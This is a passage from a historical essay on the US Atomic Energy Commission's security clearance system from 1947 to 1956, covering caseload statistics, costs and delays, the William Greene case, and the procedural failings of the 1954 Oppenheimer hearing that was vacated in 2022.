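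The AEC kept a statement of its evaluation in its own file and generally did not send it to the FBI. If the person then applied to another agency, such as the Defense Department, that agency would not automatically learn that the AEC had granted a clearance. According to the minutes, the files were incomplete in this sense.

Old accusations could also resurface within the AEC. The agency rechecked clearances after several years, and it searched the files again for derogatory information before giving someone access to more sensitive secrets. Another AEC official told the committee that when staff found such information, they checked for an earlier hearing, which often delayed the decision. If the AEC had cleared an engineer after a hearing in 1951, it would at least have a record of that hearing. But if he moved to an Air Force contractor two years later, he might have to answer the same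 accusation from the beginning.

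## How many cases were there, and how did they end?

From January 1947 to the end of 1950, the FBI investigated about 200,000 people for the AEC. The AEC opened a further review in about 2,300 of these cases. It cleared about 700 people, and the other 1,600 left or were refused. After 1950, the best figures come from the AEC's weapons offices, which sent 56 cases to formal hearings in three years. By mid-1953, the AEC had cleared 28 of these people and refused 18.

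### The first four years

The Atomic Energy Commission's count of people investigated included job applicants and the entire staff it took over from the Army. Serious doubts were rare, and only 1.15% of these people came under review. About 30% of those reviewed got a clearance. The other 1,600, or 0.8% of everyone investigated, left or were refused.

The AEC's figures don't separate people it refused clearance from employees who resigned or whose jobs ended before it made a decision. The refusal rate could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 0.8% of everyone investigated.

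Ordinary staff turnover probably explains only a small part of the 1,600, which suggests that most either were refused or left because of the review. The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) reported that its operating contractors lost 1.3% of their employees a month in 1955. If that rate had applied in the late 1940s and each review had taken four months, about 120 of the 2,300 people would have left anyway. The true number would be higher if reviews took longer or if many applicants found other work while they waited.

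The AEC's categories also have no clear place for applicants who withdrew, since someone not yet hired cannot resign. The agency may have counted these people among the 1,600 or left them out. It listed no cases as still open, although some reviews must have been under way at the end of 1950.

The 700 clearances are also a mixed group, some granted after more investigation, some after an informal interview and some after a formal hearing. The total therefore does not show how many hearings the AEC held in these years or how often people won them.

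There were more doubtful cases than the AEC's advisers had expected. The 1947 forecast by the lawyers Alexander and Finley works out at 0.34% of clearances, but the review rate over the four years was more than three times as high. The written criteria that the AEC issued in 1948 and 1949 may have raised the rate by giving officials more specific things to look for. The two lawyers may also have meant only the more serious cases.

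### The weapons offices, 1950 to 1953

The Santa Fe Operations Office kept more detailed figures for the weapons programme. It requested about 21,000 investigations in the two years from July 1950. The next year it sent 7,268 requests to the Civil Service Commission and 3,692 to the FBI, for a three-year total of about 32,000.

In the same three years, the office handled an estimated 700 "hold" cases, in which a local security branch had found substantially derogatory information. That is about 2.2% of the investigations requested, nearly twice the AEC's earlier review rate.

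| | Whole AEC, January 1947 to December 1950 | Weapons offices, July 1950 to June 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | About 200,000 people | About 32,000 requests |
| Doubtful cases | About 2,300 further reviews | About 700 holds |
| Formal hearings | Not listed separately | 56 |
| Cleared | About 700, with or without a hearing | 28 after a hearing |
| Refused | Part of a group of 1,600 | 18 after a hearing |
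| Left before a decision | Part of the same 1,600 | Not listed separately |
| Hearing cases without a decision | Not listed | 8 pending, 2 cancelled |

A hold came at an earlier stage than the AEC's further review, so the difference between the two rates does not necessarily mean that weapons workers had more troubling pasts. The regional office first checked whether the information was substantially derogatory, then asked Washington whether to conduct an interview or a hearing. Some holds may have ended at that check, and the AEC might never have counted them as further reviews.

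The changes of September 1950, which gave applicants hearings and restricted private talks with employers, sent more cases through the formal process. The two sets of figures overlap for the second half of 1950, so adding them would count some people twice.

Only 8% of the holds led to a formal hearing. The AEC had decided 46 of these cases by mid-1953 and cleared 61% of the people involved. The much lower rate of 30% for the earlier period covers everyone under review, so the two percentages describe different groups. Suppose, for example, that 100 people have doubtful files. The AEC clears 20 after an interview, 60 withdraw, and 20 go to a hearing, where 12 win. The success rate at hearings is 60%, but only 32 of the 100 people are cleared.

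The people who went to a hearing were also probably not typical. They were willing to spend time and perhaps money on a defence, and some had their employers' support. Someone with an equally good defence might have taken another job instead. The 61% therefore does not measure what would have happened if everyone under review had insisted on a hearing.

There were 18 refusals after a hearing, roughly one for every 1,800 of the about 32,000 investigations requested. This rate leaves out anyone who lost a clearance without a hearing, including people who did not answer the notification letter in time.

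### After 1953

The public figures became less useful just as the AEC was changing its rules. In its report for the first half of 1956, the agency described its new hearing procedure but did not give the number of hearings, refusals or withdrawals under the old one. It did report that in the spring of 1956 it had 6,319 employees of its own, while its contractors had 89,204 people in operations and research and 11,777 in construction and design.

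These numbers allow a rough estimate of the later caseload. In 1955 the operating contractors hired 1.9 people a month for every 100 they employed, or around 20,000 in the year. If every new employee had needed an investigation and the AEC had reviewed 1.15% of them, there would have been about 230 reviews. The real number could have been quite different, because some of the new staff did not need access to secrets, some needed only the lower L clearance, and the AEC also reviewed applicants whom the contractors never hired.

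The government collected separate statistics on its own employees under Executive Order 10450. The *Quarterly Commission Report Covering Period October 1 Through December 31, 1953* (1954), for example, included the results of agencies' actions on cases. But by 1956 the AEC's operating contractors employed about 14 people for every one employed by the agency itself, so even complete figures on federal staff would have left out most of the people who needed an AEC clearance.

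### Time and cost

An ordinary clearance often took longer than the 45 days or so that an FBI investigation took. In December 1955, security officials preparing for the next year's Pacific tests allowed 120 days for a Q clearance and 60 for an L clearance. The longer period had to cover the whole process, including the time AEC staff needed to read the FBI's report.

Contractors adapted to these delays. Until the spring of 1955, Holmes & Narver cancelled an applicant's Q clearance if it had not hired the person within 90 days. The AEC then agreed to let the firm keep unused clearances active, so that it had people ready to start. This was sensible for a remote site that could need workers suddenly, but it also meant that the firm had more active clearances than people using them.

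The weapons offices increased their personnel security staff from 29 in mid-1950 to 45 in mid-1953. They had almost 11,000 investigation requests in the last year of that period, or about 240 for each staff member, in addition to the difficult cases. An earlier effort to reduce unnecessary requests had lightened the work. At Los Alamos the AEC shrank the areas that people needed a Q clearance to enter unescorted. This and tighter checks on requests cut the number of Q clearances processed by 3,750 in one year, although the workforce and the rate of hiring did not fall.

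An FBI investigation cost $205 in 1953, so the weapons offices' 3,692 requests to the bureau that year would have cost about $757,000. At that price, the 200,000 investigations of the AEC's first four years would have cost $41 million, or about $18,000 for each case that led to a further review. The real cost was probably different because prices changed and some investigations took more work. But the calculation shows that the AEC spent far more on investigating people who raised no serious doubt than on deciding the doubtful cases.

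Delays in doubtful cases are harder to measure. Eight of the 56 hearing cases at the weapons offices were still waiting for a final decision in mid-1953. Neither those figures nor the AEC's earlier totals show how long people were suspended from work. The suspension at Brookhaven in 1947 lasted four months, but one case is not enough to establish an average.

The Defense Department had similar trouble with cases involving its contractors' employees. Young reports that its hearing and appeal boards had a backlog by mid-1954 and that long delays followed. That July the department appointed a committee to suggest improvements. Adding boards had not made the system consistent either, because the regional boards followed different procedures and worded their charges differently.

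### Emergency clearances and the 1949 inquiry

The AEC could avoid a delay by granting an emergency clearance. If an unfavourable FBI report arrived later, the AEC could revoke the clearance, but the person might already have learned the secrets.

Emergency clearances became part of a much larger political dispute in 1949. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, whose party had lost control of Congress the previous November, accused the AEC of "incredible mismanagement". The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy investigated, and its first public sessions, from 26 May to 6 June, take up 179 pages of its *Investigation into United States atomic energy project* (1949).

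The dispute also covered research fellowships that involved no secret work. The Federation of American Scientists described one group that strongly opposed using federal money to educate subversives but did not want to find out who they were, partly because of the expense and partly because of what the federation called "the inevitable extension of political policing". The objection was fair, because investigating each student would have cost as much as investigating a weapons worker, without directly protecting any secrets.

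On 6 October the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy voted along party lines to drop the mismanagement charges, the Federation of American Scientists reported. At the same meeting, the committee agreed unanimously to hold closed inquiries into two other atomic energy problems. It then published an 87-page report, *Investigation into Atomic Energy Commission* (1949).

According to Time, the ten Democrats praised the AEC for a satisfactory balance between "security by achievement" and "security by concealment". By achievement they meant progress such as the growth of the weapon stockpile, which had been close to inadequate in 1947. Six Republicans voted against the report. The majority judged the agency as a whole, and its progress on weapons could not show whether it had been right to clear any particular person.

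The AEC granted all 13 emergency clearances that Holmes & Narver requested, and none caused trouble later. This is only weak evidence that emergency clearances were safe. At a review rate of 1.15%, 13 people chosen at random would include an average of 0.15 doubtful cases, and there would be an 86% chance of finding none. The firm's record does show that it used emergency clearances sparingly.

### Two employees before a board

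The AEC held its hearings in private, so there are few detailed accounts of what happened to ordinary employees. Other federal programmes are better documented. In 1955 the lawyer Adam Yarmolinsky published 50 case studies covering government staff, defence contractors' employees, military personnel, port workers and Americans employed by international agencies.

Yarmolinsky read from one hearing in a radio talk, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Security and civil rights*. A board member asked an employee whether he would come forward with the information or try to shield his brother if he knew that his brother belonged to an organisation on the Attorney General's list. The employee replied that he did not understand what he was supposed to be shielding his brother from.

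The question had some connection with security, since a board might want to know whether family loyalty would affect how someone handled secrets. But it was hypothetical, and membership of a listed organisation was not in itself a crime. An employee who had done nothing wrong could easily make a bad impression, because the board could doubt his sincerity if he said he would report his brother and his reliability if he said he would not.

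William Greene's case is unusually well documented because he took it to court. According to Young, Greene joined the Engineering and Research Corporation in 1937 as a junior engineer and draftsman and rose to vice president and general manager, with a salary of $18,000 a year. The Army gave him a Confidential clearance in August 1949 and two Top Secret clearances over the next six months.

On 21 November 1951 the armed services' security board warned the company that it planned to revoke Greene's clearance, and that the company might therefore lose its own authority to hold secret material. The company's president replied that Greene was loyal and prudent, but the board revoked the clearance on 11 December.

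The allegations against Greene included visiting embassies, attending a dinner held by a Communist front organisation and associating closely with Communists. His colleagues explained the embassy visits at the hearing, and Greene said the Communists had been friends of his former wife. The appeal board restored his clearance on 29 January 1952, 49 days after he lost it and ten weeks after the first warning to his employer.

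This was quick by the standards of the time, but the decision in Greene's favour did not last. In March 1953 the Secretary of Defense abolished both of the boards that had handled the case, and their replacements did not begin work until May. On 17 April, before the new boards had started, the Secretary of the Navy reopened the case in a letter to the company. Greene lost his clearance and his job that year, although the Navy Secretary had not held a new hearing.

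A count of hearings made in February 1952 would have listed Greene among the people who won. The 28 favourable decisions at the AEC's weapons offices likewise show only what the AEC had decided by June 1953. Some of those 28 people may have had to defend themselves again when the agency rechecked their files.

### People outside the count

Many doubtful applicants never reached an AEC decision. When an employer withdrew a clearance request after a private talk with a security officer, the AEC recorded no refusal. After Washington restricted these talks, similar applicants began to appear among the hold cases. Some of the increase in the weapons offices' caseload may therefore have come from better recording of an existing problem.

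Employers could still withdraw requests for other reasons. At Oak Ridge, the contractor withdrew its requests for 17 applicants after polygraph tests. These applicants lost their chance of a job, but their cases do not count as refusals by the AEC.

Most withdrawals had more ordinary causes. From January 1949 to June 1951, Holmes & Narver obtained about 2,900 new Q clearances and 4,100 P approvals. Another 1,500 cases ended without either a clearance or a formal refusal because people had withdrawn their job applications, failed the medical requirements, or were unavailable for another reason. These were about 18% of all cases, although the total may count people twice if they had both a P approval and a Q clearance.

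This makes withdrawals very hard to interpret. A carpenter might have withdrawn because he did not want investigators to ask about his politics, or because he had found work closer to home, and he could give his employer the second reason when the first was true. A count of formal refusals alone would miss the people whom the process had discouraged, but counting every withdrawal as a security case would greatly exaggerate the problem.

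Many requests also ended because the work changed. Early in 1954, a military task group reviewed its pending requests for Q clearances and kept only those for people who might need one later in their tour. The number pending fell from 166 to 39 in less than six weeks, mostly because the group already had enough cleared people to do its job.

Counts of cases could not include the scientists who, as Lilienthal had warned, decided not to apply. To count them, the AEC would have needed to survey scientists outside the programme about why they had stayed away. Even then, it would have been hard to separate fear of investigation from dislike of secrecy, weapons work or government salaries.

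The totals also cannot show how often the AEC was wrong, because it had no independent way to check most of its decisions. People who were refused clearance never had the chance to endanger secrets, so nobody could know whether they would have. Someone who was cleared and caused no known trouble might have been a reliable engineer or a spy whom nobody caught.

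## What did the Oppenheimer hearing show about the rules?

J. Robert Oppenheimer's hearing in April and May 1954 showed that the AEC could give someone nearly every right in its 1950 regulation and still treat them unfairly. Oppenheimer received detailed charges, brought four lawyers and could question every witness who appeared. But the regulation let officials choose the board, hire a lawyer to assist it and decide which documents the defence could see, and the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted Oppenheimer out of the programme. The reasons for taking away his clearance also changed at each stage, and he had no chance to answer the final version. In December 2022 the Energy Secretary vacated the decision because of these procedural failures.

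### Cleared in 1947, suspended in 1953

Oppenheimer was among the people the AEC took over from the Army, so the FBI had to investigate him again. Its agents interviewed about two dozen of his associates, and General Groves and Secretary of War Patterson wrote in his support. By then the government knew that he had Communist friends and relatives and that he had lied to a security officer in 1943. On 11 August 1947 the commissioners, including Strauss, voted unanimously to give him a Q clearance.

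Oppenheimer's advice made him enemies over the next six years. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history named after the official transcript, traces Strauss's hostility partly to a 1949 congressional hearing where Oppenheimer humiliated him with dismissive testimony about exporting radioactive isotopes. That autumn the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Strauss supported the programme.

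By 1953 Oppenheimer was only a consultant, and his contract and clearance would run out on 30 June 1954. On 7 November 1953 William Borden, a former executive director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. FBI officials thought Borden had distorted many facts, although they still considered Oppenheimer a serious threat. An AEC security official called the letter "a rehash of old stuff". But President Eisenhower's staff feared that Senator McCarthy would accuse the administration of protecting a Communist, and on 3 December Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information.

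Under the 1950 regulation, an AEC official decided whether someone kept working while their case went on. In Oppenheimer's case, the President had already made that decision a week before the commissioners voted to open the AEC's own procedure.

On 21 December Strauss and the General Manager, Kenneth Nichols, showed Oppenheimer a list of charges and suggested that he might resign. They gave him less than a day to choose and did not let him take the list away. He refused, telling Strauss that resigning would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve the government. His lawyers later suggested that the AEC restore his clearance and not use his services before it expired, but Strauss and Nichols rejected this. Commissioner Eugene Zuckert also considered letting Oppenheimer's contract lapse but concluded that this was "not practical", according to Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*.

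### The charges

*K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953) set out 24 allegations and suspended Oppenheimer's clearance on 23 December. All but one of the allegations concerned his Communist and left-wing ties between 1938 and 1946.

The most damaging episode involved Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French at Berkeley and a close friend of Oppenheimer. In late 1942 or early 1943, Chevalier told Oppenheimer that an acquaintance, George Eltenton, could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to help but did not report the approach until August 1943, when he told Colonel Boris Pash of Army intelligence an invented story about three approaches. He withheld Chevalier's name until Groves ordered him to give it that December.

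The remaining allegation was about the hydrogen bomb. According to Nichols's letter, Oppenheimer had opposed the weapon on moral, technical and political grounds, continued to resist after President Truman decided to proceed, and persuaded other scientists not to work on it. The AEC's published criteria did not list bad advice or opposition to a weapon, although officials could go beyond the list. Nichols later wrote that he had been unhappy about including the subject. Harold Green drafted the charges as an AEC lawyer (*Harold Green; Drafted Oppenheimer Disloyalty Charges*).

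The letter was generous in some respects. It gave names and dates, and it allowed 30 days for a reply instead of the ten set by the regulation. Oppenheimer obtained three extensions and answered on 4 March 1954. In his reply, *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols*, he denied ever joining the Communist Party but conceded that he might well have appeared close to it.

Nichols wrote that the allegations raised questions about Oppenheimer's honesty, conduct and loyalty "until disproved". The 1950 regulation had implicitly put the burden of proof on the person under review, and Nichols now stated this openly. He also cited the Atomic Energy Act's test and the "clearly consistent" test of Executive Order 10450, and Oppenheimer had to satisfy both.

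### Choosing the board

Strauss himself, rather than a manager, chose the three members of the Personnel Security Board, largely because he thought they would vote against Oppenheimer, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. The chairman was Gordon Gray, president of the University of North Carolina, the post Frank Graham had held when the AEC cleared him in 1948. The others were Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemist at Northwestern University.

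The regulation barred anyone who had already made up his mind from serving on the hearing board, but not from choosing its members. Strauss, who chose them, was also one of the five commissioners who would vote at the end. Oppenheimer told the AEC on 17 March that he knew of no reason to challenge any member, but he could not have objected to how they were selected, because he knew nothing about it.

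Some evidence suggests that Strauss did not control the board. All three members found Oppenheimer loyal, which was awkward for Strauss, and Evans voted to clear him. Time's *THE ATOM* criticised two columnists for ignoring Gray's record and integrity when they implied that his findings were part of a plot. An honest board could still have reached a distorted result if officials controlled what it heard.

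### Roger Robb

The 1950 regulation allowed a board to have a professional assistant. Strauss went outside the AEC to fill the role and recruited Roger Robb, a combative trial lawyer and experienced prosecutor. Robb presented the case against Oppenheimer, who testified for 27 hours. One observer thought Robb treated Oppenheimer as if he were charged with high treason.

Robb's role was hard to reconcile with an "inquiry and not a trial". The regulation told board members not to behave like prosecutors, but it gave no such instruction to their assistant, Robb. He could therefore present one side of the case, while the board's chairman could regard himself as neutral. Oppenheimer's chief lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, gave Robb a list of his witnesses. Robb refused to give him one in return, so the defence had less time to prepare its questions.

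The board spent the week of 5 April, before the hearing opened, reading the investigation files. The regulation required it to consider FBI reports and prohibited Oppenheimer from seeing them, so the reading followed the rules. But Robb was with the members that week and gave them one-sided explanations of the AEC's security policies and rules of evidence. Garrison also asked to go through the file with the board, and the AEC refused. The rules did not allow an assistant to give the board an opinion on the merits of a case, and it is hard to see how Robb could have guided its members through the file for a week without conveying one.

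The board heard testimony that filled about 3,000 pages and wrote that it had read a similar amount of file material. Nobody representing Oppenheimer was in a position to point out errors in the files. The Atomic Energy Commission's majority stressed that he had confronted and cross-examined all the witnesses. That was true of the forty people who testified, but not of the informants in the FBI reports.

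Robb also prepared at least one witness with material from the case. Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, testified that Oppenheimer was loyal but that, as a matter of wisdom and judgment, it would be wiser not to clear him. Oppenheimer's biographer Martin Sherwin told The New York Sun (*Move To Restore Reputation Of 'Father of A-Bomb'*) that Robb had met Teller the night before and told him things Robb knew would upset him. Lawyers commonly meet their witnesses before a trial, but this was an inquiry, and the board was entitled to know that its own assistant had shaped the testimony.

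### Documents as traps

Before the hearing, Garrison asked for documents about Oppenheimer's 1947 clearance and other matters. Nichols replied that the AEC would provide relevant material but would itself decide what was relevant and safe to release. He then refused every document on Garrison's list. Officials declassified some of these papers during the hearing, in time for Robb to use them in cross-examination.

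The case of Rossi Lomanitz, one of Oppenheimer's former students, illustrates the effect. Oppenheimer testified that he would not have supported Lomanitz's return to the atomic project in 1943 if he had known that Lomanitz was a Communist. Robb then produced records of conversations from that year in which Oppenheimer had told an Army officer that Lomanitz was a Communist. *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* (1954), an essay in *Partisan Review*, argues that Oppenheimer would never have made this mistake if he had seen the records first. If the records had confirmed his honesty two or three times instead of contradicting him, the board might have been inclined to trust him.

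Trial lawyers use unseen records to test honesty because a witness who has seen every document can adjust his story to fit them. But the surprise questions about Lomanitz probably tested Oppenheimer's memory more than his honesty. The conversations were more than ten years old, and Oppenheimer had little reason to lie about something the government already knew from him. He had told an officer about Lomanitz's politics and had written to the same officer in support of Lomanitz. The Commission later counted the contradiction as one of his falsehoods anyway.

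### Lawyers without clearance

Oppenheimer's lawyers were partly to blame for their lack of clearances. They discussed clearances with Strauss and Nichols on 18 January 1954, but Garrison decided on 3 February not to apply. On 26 March he asked for one lawyer to be cleared, and Nichols answered that it was too late to finish the background investigation before the case ended.

At the FBI's usual pace of about 45 days, a defence lawyer who applied in January could have been cleared by early March, more than a month before the hearing. One who applied on 26 March would have waited until about 10 May, four days after the last day of testimony. But Robb got his clearance in eight days with Strauss's help, and at that speed the AEC could have cleared the second applicant by 3 April. The regulation did not require the AEC to treat both sides' applications equally, so an official could speed up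 one and not the other.

The chairman sent Garrison and his colleagues out of the room at least three times because of secret material, leaving Oppenheimer without a lawyer. Nichols pointed out that Oppenheimer himself could read any classified document that Robb introduced. However, Oppenheimer could not discuss those documents with his lawyers.

Oppenheimer was still much better off than most people who faced an AEC board. His lawyers worked without a fee, and John W. Davis, a famous constitutional lawyer, helped write the brief to the Commission. A machinist at Oak Ridge who received the same notification letter might have faced the board without a lawyer.

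### Listening to the defence

The FBI also spied on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. On 21 December, he went from Strauss's office to consult two former AEC lawyers, and FBI microphones recorded their discussion. Linder (2020), in *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)*, reports that agents bugged Garrison's office too. The historian Priscilla McMillan counted at least 273 reports based on wiretaps that an FBI liaison officer carried to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. Strauss later thanked the bureau because the AEC had learned from the surveillance what Oppenheimer was planning.

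The 1950 regulation did not exclude wiretap evidence, but the greater harm was to Oppenheimer's preparation. Robb could plan his questions using what Oppenheimer's lawyers had told each other in private, which made the right to a lawyer much less useful. Neither the defence nor most of the commissioners knew about the surveillance, so they could not object to it during the case.

The AEC also broke the hearing's confidentiality. Gray assured witnesses more than thirty times that the AEC would not take the initiative in releasing their testimony. Garrison gave the charges and Oppenheimer's answer to *The New York Times* on the first day, because he expected McCarthy to reveal the story. On 15 June the AEC published the whole transcript, with secrets removed. The AEC justified this by pointing to the defence's own releases, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but most of the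 witnesses had released nothing.

### How the grounds changed

The case went through four written stages in just over six months.

| Stage | Main grounds against Oppenheimer | His chance to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nichols's letter, 23 December 1953 | Communist ties, the Chevalier incident, opposition to the hydrogen bomb | A written answer and a hearing |
| Majority of the Gray board, 27 May 1954 | Disregard for security, susceptibility to influence, his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, lack of candour | A written brief, due ten days after he received the findings |
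| Nichols's recommendation, 12 June 1954 | Closeness to Communism, untrustworthiness, obstruction of security officers, limited usefulness | None before the decision |
| Majority of the Commission, 29 June 1954 | Defects of character, shown by six instances, and continuing associations | None |

Gray and Morgan found most of the allegations true or substantially true, but they also found Oppenheimer loyal and credited him with "a high degree of discretion" about secrets. They rejected the allegation that he had openly opposed the hydrogen bomb project or refused to cooperate after Truman's decision. But they concluded that the work would have gone faster if he had supported it enthusiastically, and that the country's security interests were therefore affected "whatever the motivation". They could not find that reinstating him would be clearly consistent with those interests, so they recommended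 against it.

Under this reasoning, an adviser could lose a clearance for lacking enthusiasm. Time reported that Oppenheimer's lawyers asked in their appeal how scientists could risk advising the government if a security board might later judge how eager they had been. The board's statement that nobody should be tried for their opinions offered little protection, because an adviser who sincerely thinks a weapon is a mistake cannot easily be enthusiastic about it.

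Evans dissented. He noted that the AEC already had most of the information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and argued that Oppenheimer was "less of a security risk" in 1954 than he had been then. Time quoted Evans as saying that Oppenheimer's answers in cross-examination showed him to be naive but extremely honest. Evans thought it was unfair to reopen the case on old facts, but the 1950 regulation did not bar the AEC from doing so, and Executive Order 10450 had introduced a stricter test since 1947.

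Nichols agreed with the majority's recommendation, but described Oppenheimer as "a Communist in every sense except that he did not carry a party card". He judged that the Chevalier incident showed Oppenheimer was untrustworthy, and that his false statements might have been criminal. He also noted that the AEC had used Oppenheimer on only three occasions, for six days in all, since he left the General Advisory Committee. This helped show how much the AEC would lose without him, but it also weakened the case for acting urgently, because Oppenheimer was seeing few new secrets.

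### The missing appeal

Nichols sent Oppenheimer the Gray board's findings promptly, which the 1950 regulation did not expressly require. Oppenheimer could then have asked the Personnel Security Review Board to review the case. In his covering letter of 28 May, Nichols (1954) wrote that he would make his own recommendation after any such review and that the commissioners would make the final decision.

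The General Manager normally decided clearances, but on 18 May the commissioners voted three to two to bring each step of the Oppenheimer case before them. When the Atomic Energy Commission published Commissioner Joseph Campbell's opinion, it recorded that he had opposed changing the rules in the middle of a case. Although one of the five commissioners was Strauss, the change could have helped Oppenheimer, since the General Manager who had signed the charges would no longer judge him alone.

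Oppenheimer, whose contract had only a month left, gave up his right to go before the Review Board on 1 June and asked the Commission to hear his lawyers directly. The commissioners refused to hear oral argument and gave Garrison until 7 June to file a brief. Garrison protested that the Review Board could have chosen to hear oral argument, and that the Commission should allow itself the same choice now that it was departing from the usual procedure.

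In an ordinary case, the manager's findings went to the person under review, who then had 20 days to file an appeal brief. In Oppenheimer's case, Nichols finished his recommendation five days after the deadline for the brief and did not send it to the defence. Oppenheimer's lawyers had to argue against the Gray board's reasons without knowing what Nichols would tell the commissioners.

### Character or secrecy?

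On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission announced that it had voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer access to Restricted Data. Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell signed the majority opinion, and Thomas Murray supported the result in a separate opinion. Campbell also argued that commissioners should act like an appeal court and uphold the General Manager unless there was new evidence or a procedural violation. Henry Smyth, a physicist, dissented.

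The Atomic Energy Commission majority wrote that it had attached no importance to Oppenheimer's opinions on the hydrogen bomb. It relied on "fundamental defects" in his character and on associations with Communists that had gone beyond prudence. It gave six examples of dishonesty:

- the story he told Pash about Chevalier;
- his contradictory testimony about Lomanitz;
- his apparent denial in 1943 that he knew Rudy Lambert, a Communist official he had met at least six times;
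- a 1949 letter to a newspaper that seemed to contradict his testimony to Congress about the physicist Bernard Peters;
- his description of the General Advisory Committee as "surprisingly unanimous" on the hydrogen bomb, although Glenn Seaborg, who missed the meeting, had written to him with a different view;
- a 1950 statement that he had not known Joseph Weinberg was a Communist, which contradicted what he had told an Army officer in 1943.

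At least two of these could not have appeared in the notification letter. Oppenheimer gave the testimony about Lomanitz at the hearing, and the commissioners did not know that Seaborg's letter existed until Robb produced it there. The regulation allowed a board to suggest amending the allegations during a hearing, with more time for the person to respond, but Campbell's detailed chronology of the case includes no amendment. Oppenheimer could try to explain himself when Robb questioned him, but he had no notice that these answers would become grounds for refusing him clearance.

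Smyth addressed each example. He thought the Lambert and Weinberg contradictions depended on a garbled transcript, and that the letter about Peters expressed a belief that a scientist should not lose a teaching job over political views. Seaborg had described his own letter as tentative and raised no objection when the committee reviewed its advice in December 1949. Oppenheimer had also left Seaborg's letter in files that he handed over to the AEC, which suggests he was not trying to hide it. Smyth considered only the Chevalier incident serious, and he called it inexcusable.

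The disagreement was mainly about what "security risk" meant. The majority expected someone with Oppenheimer's access to meet "exemplary standards" of reliability and self-discipline. In his published dissent, Smyth argued that character and associations mattered only if they affected the chance that someone would reveal secrets, deliberately or by accident. Eleven years of surveillance had produced no sign that Oppenheimer had revealed any.

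Smyth's reading was closer to the 1946 Act than the majority's. The majority wrote that the Act required the commissioners to judge a person's "character, associations, and loyalty", but section 10 required the FBI to report on these subjects and the AEC to decide whether the person's access would endanger the country. However, a man who lies to investigators about an espionage attempt can endanger secrets without giving any away, because the spies may remain free to approach someone else. Smyth gave this danger little weight because the incident was old and Oppenheimer had never repeated it.

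### The case for the decision

Oppenheimer's lies to Pash are the main reason some people still defend the outcome. He waited eight months to report an attempt to obtain atomic secrets, invented details that sent investigators after people who did not exist, and admitted under oath that withholding Chevalier's name had impeded the investigation. The majority also noted that he had committed either a crime in 1943, if the story he told then was false, or perjury in 1954, if it was true. Smyth replied that Oppenheimer had told the FBI in 1946 that the story was invented, and had said so again at the hearing before Robb produced the recording.

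Oppenheimer also remained friends with Chevalier and visited him in Paris in December 1953. Smyth described a dinner and a drive to meet the novelist André Malraux, who was by then an active anti-Communist. But the AEC's criteria counted close continuing associations. A junior engineer who had lied to protect a friend in an espionage case and then stayed close to that friend would probably have lost his clearance. Groves, who had hired Oppenheimer and defended the choice, testified that he would not clear him under the standards of 1954. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1990 that Oppenheimer had received special protection for years and that it was remarkable he had ever held a high clearance.

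Time's *National Affairs* found "ample evidence" in the transcript for the Gray board's decision. That is fair under the standard the board had to apply, which let it deny someone clearance without proving that he was dangerous. But the AEC had withheld documents and eavesdropped on the defence. In a properly run hearing, the board might have reached the same result on the Chevalier incident alone, though it would have been much less likely to treat old lapses of memory as a pattern of lying.

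### The scientists' response

At Los Alamos, 494 scientists signed a petition against the Gray board's recommendation. They accepted that the government could choose its advisers, but objected to using the clearance system for "dispensing with the services of a loyal but unwanted consultant". The AEC could have achieved the same practical result by not consulting Oppenheimer, without declaring him unfit.

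The council of the American Physical Society took no position on whether Oppenheimer met the AEC's requirements, but it was "deeply perturbed" by the considerations the board had used against him even though the board considered him loyal and discreet.

After leaving the AEC, Green published a criticism of the criteria, which he thought too vague to show which of two imperfect people was the greater risk. His criticism matters particularly because he had turned Oppenheimer's file into formal charges himself. The Oppenheimer decision had a similar problem, since Smyth could give the most weight to years of discretion and the majority to the lies, and both could call the result an overall, common-sense judgment. However, even very precise criteria would not have stopped Strauss from choosing the board or reading the reports on the defence.

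In July 1954 the Federation of American Scientists gave Strauss two short statements proposing improvements to personnel security. According to Aftergood's *FAS Statement on Personnel Security (1954)* (2006), they aimed to protect the rights of current and prospective government employees and to promote the country's "true security". That November, a scientist wrote that the government should classify less information, clarify its criteria and give more weight to years of faithful service. Classifying less would have meant that fewer people needed a clearance. The other two changes would have helped someone like Oppenheimer, who had a long record of good service since his offences.

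### The order of December 2022

Oppenheimer never regained his clearance, though President Johnson presented him with the AEC's Enrico Fermi Award in 1963. He died in 1967. Scientists and historians campaigned for years to reverse the 1954 decision, but two energy secretaries in the Obama administration declined to do so.

On 16 December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the AEC's 1954 decision against Oppenheimer. She concluded that the AEC had broken its own procedures seriously enough to make the case less fair. Granholm (2022) added in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* that more evidence of bias had emerged over time. The order did not posthumously restore Oppenheimer's clearance or declare the charges false.

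Granholm declined to decide whether Oppenheimer should have had access to Restricted Data. She explained that clearance decisions depend on assessing witnesses and evidence at the time, which the department could not do seventy years later. This limit was sensible because wiretaps and withheld documents can make a hearing unfair whether or not the accused lied.

Bernstein criticised her for glossing over evidence that Oppenheimer had once belonged to the Communist Party. Historians still disagree about whether he had. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, working with the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev, concluded in 2009 that Soviet intelligence had repeatedly tried to recruit Oppenheimer but never succeeded.

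## What changed after 1954?

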